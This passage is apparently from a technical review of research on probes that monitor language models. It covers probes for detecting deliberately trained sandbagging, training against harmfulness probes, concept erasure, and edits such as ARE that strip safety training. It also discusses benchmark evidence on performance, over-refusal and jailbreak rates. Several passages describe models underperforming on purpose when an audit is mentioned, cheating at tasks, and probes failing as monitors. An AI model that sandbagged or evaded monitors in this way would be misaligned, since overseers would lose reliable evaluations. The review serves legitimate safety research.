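4. Tested both probes on 100 new images with the concept and 100 without it.

The second probe was trained without any images of the concept, yet it averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions averaged 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms.

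Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Their experiment shows that accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness, but their conclusion may overstate the role of correlations. The false positives were images with high scores along the first probe's direction, so a second probe trained on them will recover part of that direction whatever it represents. With so few training images and so many numbers per activation, ordinary probes separated their training images perfectly for every concept. Many directions can do that, and which one the fitting procedure finds depends partly on chance.

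### A control that works for only one training run

Soopal and colleagues tested whether matched negative examples could stop a probe from detecting fine-tuning instead of sandbagging. Their sandbagging models were versions of Qwen 2.5-3B with low-rank adapters. The first version's accuracy fell from 54% to 2% when the prompt mentioned the audit. For the control, they trained a second adapter on the same prompts with only correct answers, so both models were fine-tuned but only one sandbagged.

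The control worked within that one pair, where the new probe separated the sandbagging model from its harmless twin with an AUC of 1.000 and flagged at most 1.5% of the twin's examples. But the probe also flagged 25.5% of the examples from a harmless model trained on a different mix of data.

They then repeated the training with new random seeds to produce new pairs of models. On three of these pairs, the original probe's AUC was 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489. The first two values are far below 0.5, which means the probe usually ranked the harmless twin as more suspicious than the sandbagging model. The probe had learned something specific to one training run.

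Training on several runs helped only a little. Soopal and colleagues trained probes on four pairs and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each pair. They had decided beforehand that the method would pass if at least four of the five tests reached an AUC of 0.9 with no more than 10% false positives. Only one test did, and in the worst case the probe flagged 65.5% of the harmless twin's examples. Adding two other kinds of harmless model raised the number of successful tests to two. One of the five "sandbagging" models had failed to learn the behaviour, so there was nothing to detect in that test, but the method would have failed even without that test.

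Some probes also flagged a harmless model that changed only the format of its answers when the prompt mentioned the audit, so they apparently responded to any change that the audit triggered. These results come from ordinary probes on a small model with one deliberately trained behaviour, and the attacks targeted the text detector, not the probes. The results still show that developers should split data by training run when testing a probe for a trained behaviour, because testing on new prompts to the same model would have made the matched probe look almost perfect.

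### High scores in the wrong place

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes a probe whose score peaked on a harmless word. The abliterated Llama model, trained against continuously updated linear probes, reinterpreted a request and wrote a dessert recipe. The researchers fitted a new linear probe to the finished model and scored every token of the answer. The average score was 0.37, which they count as benign, but the scores were highest on the word "bomb".

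The researchers take this as a sign that harmfulness remains detectable after training. But the recipe contains no harmful instructions, and "bomb" in it refers to a dessert. A probe that responded only to harmful content in the answer should not single out that word. The result may be due to labelling every token according to the answer it appears in, because "bomb" is probably common in harmful answers.

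Alternatively, the activation at "bomb" may still carry information from the original request. The probe would then be detecting a harmful request, which may be useful to an operator but isn't the same as detecting a harmful answer. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could ask for a dessert with "bomb" in its name and score the same recipe after that request. If the score stayed high, the word itself would be the cause. A test on one recipe wouldn't show how common the problem is.

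Testing whether a probe responds to the right location is easier with images, because some datasets include outlines of each object. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose segmentation scores, which compare the region a probe responds to with the object's outline. They also measure robustness to image augmentations, which are alterations meant to leave the concept intact. This robustness is better evidence of faithfulness than resistance to every change within a ball, because whoever chooses the alterations has already excluded those that change the concept. Probes designed to respond to an object wherever it appears, and to match its position, did consistently better on these measures. A comparable test for text would need people to mark the words that express the concept.

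### Whether a concept can be removed without other damage

The intervention test is easiest to interpret when an intervention changes one concept and nothing else. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that this is possible in linear settings but not in general. The abstract of a later version, published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026 as *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, makes the same claim. They call an intervention against harmfulness faithful if the changed activations no longer encode harmful concepts and the model keeps its harmless abilities.

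The linear part of the claim uses LEACE, whose condition prevents linear probes, but not necessarily others, from recovering the concept. The general part requires the changed activation to be statistically independent of the label, so that no probe can recover the concept. The contrast between the two settings is therefore partly due to the stricter definition of removal in the general one.

The theorem in the 2025 version assumes that the activation h has finite variance, that the concept has a fixed set of categories, and that h and the concept are statistically dependent. It defines the damage from an edit r as the average squared change, E‖r(h) − h‖², or a weighted form of it. According to the theorem, the least damaging edit that makes the activations independent of the concept replaces every activation with the overall average, which destroys all information. Yang and colleagues conclude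 that no other edit can remove the concept and preserve harmless information.

As stated, the theorem has a simple counterexample. Suppose an activation has two independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. One encodes harmfulness and the other encodes the language of the text. Setting the harmfulness feature to zero makes the activation independent of harmfulness, with an average squared change of 1. Replacing the whole activation with its average, which is zero, gives an average squared change of 2 and also removes the language feature. The theorem needs a further assumption, roughly that no part of the activation is independent of the concept.

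The conclusion doesn't follow even where the inequality holds. Suppose the activation is a single number that is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, where the sign encodes harmfulness and the size encodes something useful. Taking the absolute value removes the concept and keeps the size, with an average squared change of 10. Replacing every activation with zero removes both, with an average squared change of only 5. The smallest change to the activations therefore does not always preserve the most information, though a small change makes later layers more likely to be able to use the result.

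If harmless tasks depend on information correlated with the concept, removing all information about the concept must damage performance on those tasks. For example, a model that retained no information about whether a text describes violence could not summarise a battle properly.

Removing a concept so that non-linear probes cannot detect it is also difficult in practice. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* reports that protection against one kind of non-linear probe does not transfer to others. Avitan and Goldberg (2026), in *MANCE*, try to limit side effects by keeping edited activations close to those that natural inputs produce. They edit the activation repeatedly using the signal from a concept classifier, and project each change onto an estimate of that natural region. Across 119 settings, including 13 language models, they report the best results so far for non-linear removal. *Principled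 Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) instead converts the activation into a form meant to be independent of the concept, then rebuilds an activation from it with a chosen value of the concept. This resembles the edits to a concept's value that Canby and colleagues found more reliable than removal.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Concept Concentration (COCA), changes the training data so that a linear edit is more likely to work. For each harmful request, GPT-4o writes a response that reasons about the request, names the harmful concept, checks it and then refuses. They train models on these responses using ReFT, which learns edits to hidden activations, and LoFiT, which adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads.

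Training on COCA reduced the average success of six types of jailbreak absent from training. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 44.9% to 10.4% with LoFiT and from 44.3% to 22.4% with ReFT. The Qwen model also refused fewer harmless XSTest requests (21.2%, down from 32.8%), so the improvement doesn't come from refusing everything that sounds dangerous. Much of the benefit may come from written reasoning in general, because another reasoning-based dataset reduced jailbreak success on Llama to 17.1% with LoFiT. On Qwen, jailbreak success was 16.9% with COCA and 18.6% with the other dataset.

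Yang and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised model with a linear classifier for the concept, training aligns the covariance between activation and label with the classifier's weights. The proof covers only linear information, and they acknowledge that the models they trained have no separate classifier. After COCA training, the models name the harmful concept before they refuse, and plots of their activations show harmful and harmless prompts further apart than before, so the results do not show that COCA erases the concept of harmfulness. The training seems to make models safer by making them represent harmfulness more clearly, which should also make the concept easier for a probe to detect.

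## When the edited model keeps its baseline performance

Making a probe more robust can't harm the model if the model's weights stay fixed, because the probe only turns activations into scores and doesn't change the text the model produces. If a monitor blocks more harmless requests, the service gets worse, but the model's abilities stay the same. Baseline performance is at risk only when a developer uses the probe to alter activations while the model runs or to train the model's weights.

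The main editing experiments hardened their probes by refitting them. None trained a probe against changes within a perturbation budget, so it is still unknown whether that kind of hardening would make an edit more or less damaging.

### What the tests measure

Researchers have used "baseline performance" to mean several things, and an edit can preserve one while damaging another.

Most studies start with a test of knowledge, usually MMLU. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to MMLU's 14,042 questions and concluded that the overall score mainly reflects recall of facts rather than reasoning. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that an edited model can still reason. Latent adversarial training, for example, may have harmed Llama 3 8B's reasoning more than its recall, since it lowered the model's score on the mathematics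 test GSM8K far more than its MMLU score.

Instruction following needs its own test, like IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites losses of up to 15–20% on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended answers, when developers steer a model by changing its activations. It also warns that fluent text after one such change doesn't guarantee coherent text after another.

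Perplexity, a common measure of text quality, is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to each token of a reference text. A perplexity of 37 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely tokens. Wehner and Fritz used perplexity as their only test of general ability. On 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, it was 37.2 after preference training with a text classifier, 37.0 with one probe and 36.9 with ten. Perplexity on toxic comments rose from 39 to between 41 and 42, which is hard to count as a loss because the training was meant to make toxic text less likely. Perplexity does not measure whether the model can still answer questions.

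Developers of safety edits also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses too much can still do well on knowledge tests. They can test a wider range of abilities too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which studies a different way of preventing misbehaviour, reports separate scores for eight benchmarks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and instruction following, as well as the average.

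### Text quality after Adversarial Representation Engineering

Zhang and colleagues base their claim that ARE preserves baseline performance mainly on a comparison of how repetitive Llama2-7B's text becomes after different edits. The ARE edit appears to be the one that removes safety training, since the other methods compared are all attacks and the table labels the unedited model "No Jailbreak".

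Self-BLEU measures how much the phrases in different parts of a text overlap. Four-word repetition is 1 minus the ratio of distinct four-word sequences to all four-word sequences, and sentence repetition applies the same formula to whole sentences. Lower is better for all three. Shadow Alignment and HEDA fine-tune the model on harmful examples, while the contrast vector shifts the model's activations as it runs.

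| Source of the text | Self-BLEU | Four-word repetition | Sentence repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.008 | 1.10% | 0.00% |
| Unedited model | 0.035 | 4.01% | 0.04% |
| ARE | 0.078 | 7.53% | 0.07% |
| HEDA | 0.117 | 15.78% | 0.10% |
| Shadow Alignment | 0.215 | 23.60% | 0.06% |
| Contrast vector | 0.503 | 22.92% | 6.88% |

ARE did better than the other edits on the first two measures, but it produced about twice as much repetition as the unedited model. In a text with 200 four-word sequences, about 15 would be repeats after the edit, compared with 8 before. Part of the increase may come from the content rather than from damage to the model. Some test prompts ask for harmful instructions. The unedited model would probably refuse these requests in a few sentences, and a short refusal leaves less room for repetition than a long list of steps.

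The paper reports no test of general knowledge, reasoning or instruction following in its main text or appendix, and it doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests. TruthfulQA covers many subjects, but it measures the truthfulness that one of the edits was meant to change, so a higher score isn't evidence that the edit preserved other abilities. The paper's table gives scores of 60.10% for the edited Mistral-7B and 52.14% for Llama2-7B on this test. Zhang and colleagues have shown that ARE produces less repetitive text than three other edits, but not that it leaves baseline performance intact.

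### Scores after training against refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides much better evidence, because the researchers ran MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval after every training step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the model versions selected for the harmfulness tests. As before, "set" means 16 probes with hidden units, and DPO is preference training on 750 pairs of answers.

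| | Mistral, MMLU | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, IFEval | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56 | 39 | 45 | 61 | 50 | 58 |
| DPO | 53 | 36 | 46 | 60 | 47 | 53 |
| Frozen linear probe | 54 | 44 | 45 | 60 | 54 | 52 |
| Frozen set | 54 | 42 | 46 | 60 | 52 | 54 |
| Updated linear probe | 53 | 43 | 39 | 62 | 50 | 51 |
| Updated set | 53 | 37 | 44 | 62 | 56 | 51 |
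| Retrained linear probe | 54 | 38 | 43 | 61 | 50 | 49 |
| Retrained set | 54 | 39 | 40 | 57 | 58 | 52 |

No score collapsed, and knowledge and mathematics scores held up well. The effect on instruction following is less certain. On Llama, IFEval fell by 4 to 9 points in all six probe runs. However, all six falls are measured from the same starting score, the abliterated model's 58, and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored only 52 before abliteration. The 58 may have been partly luck, in which case the falls are partly a return to normal. On Mistral, the updated linear probe lowered IFEval from 45 to 39, but a gain on GSM8K offset most of that loss in the average.

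The researchers selected only from versions that had kept at least 95% of the original performance, so the averages show that some versions combined good performance with low harmfulness, not that training preserves performance regardless of when it stops. The four Mistral versions trained with refitted probes kept between 95% and 96% of the original average, close to the cutoff. The published curves also leave out any part of a run after performance fell below 80%.

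The tests were also small, with 285 questions for MMLU (five from each of 57 subjects) and 100 each for GSM8K and IFEval. For Mistral, the three-test average therefore has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, while the cutoff allows a loss of only 2.3 points. Because the same questions were asked before and after training, the measured change is more precise than this suggests, by an amount that depends on how many individual answers changed. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) checked a different kind of edit with 500 questions per benchmark, and its 95% intervals still extended 3.5 to 6.2 points on either side of the measured change, although the paper notes that a paired analysis would narrow them.

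A small test is more likely to let through a version that is really below the cutoff when there are many versions to choose from. If the measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points, a version that really keeps 93% of the original performance will pass the 95% cutoff about one time in four, and a run offers up to 50 versions. The reported scores come from the same questions used for selection, so they are probably slightly too high. A second set of questions, used only for the final report, would remove this bias. In a project on several kinds of misbehaviour, the AI developer Anthropic separates the benchmarks it uses to improve a method from held-out benchmarks and capability tests.

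The researchers also compared their method with DPO and two kinds of steering, but only on Mistral. Every method used the same 500, 750, 1,000 or 5,000 pairs of answers. One steering method adds a fixed vector at layer 19, equal to the difference between the mean activations of harmless and harmful answers. The other, SafeFlow, checks each new activation against 16 probes and moves it back into the region they classify as harmless.

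Training against probes gave lower harmfulness than steering at similar performance, whatever the amount of data. It also did better than DPO with up to 1,000 pairs and about as well with 5,000. With 5,000 pairs, DPO kept Mistral's three scores within one point of the original and reduced harmfulness on direct requests to 0.11. The main advantage of probes over DPO is therefore that they need less data. They also don't need two answers to the same prompt.

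These comparisons use each method's best trade-offs, the versions that no other version beats on both harmfulness and performance. A method with more versions has more chances to benefit from random error. Each probe run gave up to 50 versions, while the researchers tried SafeFlow at only seven strengths, which may slightly favour the probes.

### Problems that benchmark scores miss

Benchmarks of ordinary ability don't cover answers to harmful requests, where the quality of the text clearly suffered. A large share of the selected models' answers to these requests was disrupted text, particularly for Mistral. In one answer, the model counted up from 1 until it ran out of space. In another, it seemed to comply with a request for hidden cryptocurrency-mining software, but the program called functions that don't exist. Some answers, including on suicide, opened with inappropriate enthusiasm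 before turning to safe advice.

A developer might accept nonsense in reply to a harmful request, but it matters more if the model answers a legitimate request the same way. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but one who gets a plausible program that doesn't work may not realise anything is wrong.

The test for excessive refusals only partly addresses this. The researchers gave each model 250 harmless XSTest prompts and counted full and partial refusals. Before training, Mistral refused 2% and the abliterated Llama 1%. Most trained versions stayed at 2% or below, but the updated linear probe raised Mistral's rate to 5% and the updated set raised Llama's to 6%. The researchers conclude that training doesn't cause over-refusal. The increase from 1% to 6% is small but about three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

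A low refusal rate on harmless prompts is also less reassuring when the model hardly ever refuses even harmful requests. The grader sorted answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, with no category for disrupted or fake answers. If a trained model answered a harmless question with a program that doesn't work, the grader could count that as compliance. The researchers could check this by grading answers to the harmless prompts with the eight categories they used for harmful requests.

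The honesty experiments did not have this coherence problem, and according to the paper, the Qwen model's performance remained close to the original. However, answering honestly sometimes meant disobeying the user. When asked for a social media post with evidence that the Earth is flat, the model trained against a linear probe wrote a post that mocked the idea and explained why it was wrong. Whether this is a loss depends on what the developer wants, since people also ask for one-sided arguments for debates, satire and fiction. IFEval would not detect this change because it tests whether an answer follows checkable rules, not whether it argues what the user asked for.

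### Which conditions protect performance

Several features of these experiments could explain why performance survived, but only some have been tested separately.

The hinge loss stops at the margin. The researchers isolated the effect of this by replacing it with a logistic loss in two Mistral runs, and the trade-off hardly changed. A likely reason is that the logistic loss's gradient also fades, from 0.27 at a score of −1 to 0.02 at −4. Stopping exactly at the margin therefore doesn't seem to matter much, at least in runs this short.

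The comparison with frozen probes, which isolates the effect of refitting, doesn't suggest that refitting protects ordinary abilities. The frozen Mistral versions scored slightly higher on average than the original model on the three tests, while the refitted ones scored slightly lower. Refitting makes the training change behaviour, which probably lowers ordinary performance somewhat. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a fixed objective makes edited models repetitive and that retraining the probe avoids this. Their comparison of ARE with other edits can't test this idea, because the other edits also use different training data and methods.

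The effect of training for only a few steps is partly isolated, because the model was tested after every step and short and long training can be compared within a run. The selected honesty versions came from step 17 for the single linear probe and step 18 for the set of probes with hidden units. For the set of 16 linear probes, which gave the highest honesty, the published results end at step 24 instead of 30. A fall below the 80% cutoff would explain this, though the paper doesn't give a reason. Nobody has tested whether a smaller learning rate would allow longer training with the same effect.

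The KL anchor penalty is the most obvious protection, but the researchers did not isolate its effect by removing it or by varying its weight on the same model. Scores fell most on instruction following even though the anchor used instruction-following exchanges, so its protection may be incomplete.

Studies of other kinds of fine-tuning give some indication of the KL weight's effects. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), adding a KL penalty while teaching models to follow instructions raised the score on standard language tasks from 45.5 to 49.3 with one dataset. With another dataset, it cut the score for open-ended answers from 2.58 to 0.06. The penalty preserved old abilities but could also stop the model from learning the new one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) varied a KL weight from 0.01 to 1 while training models on a task they could cheat at. The smallest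 weight prevented nearly all the cheating except under a prompt that encouraged it, and larger weights mainly lowered accuracy. That study used the penalty to suppress a behaviour rather than to protect abilities, so its values don't apply to probe training. A developer needs to tune the weight for each model and edit.

Both ARE and the refitting experiments used low-rank adapters, and neither included full fine-tuning for comparison. The refitting experiments used rank 64 on every layer, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 3% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. An adapter limits the form of a change but not its size, and rank 16 was enough for harmless fine-tuning to undo the models' safety. The DPO runs used the same training setup and had similar losses in performance, so adapters can't explain any advantage of probes over DPO.

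**Training on the model's own answers.** When a developer trains a model to imitate other people's text, the model may pick up their style and mistakes as well as the intended behaviour. The refitting experiments avoid this by scoring answers that the current model has just written. Every probe run did this, but no experiment tested its effect separately. DPO used answers from a dataset, but it also used a different loss and no probe, so comparing it with the probe runs can't isolate the effect of using the model's own answers.

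Testing the last three conditions would require repeating a run with one change at a time, either removing the KL penalty, switching to full fine-tuning, or using prewritten answers. The researchers have released their code and trained models, which should make this easier. The tests would need many more questions than the original tests used, because otherwise an effect of two or three points would be hard to distinguish from noise.
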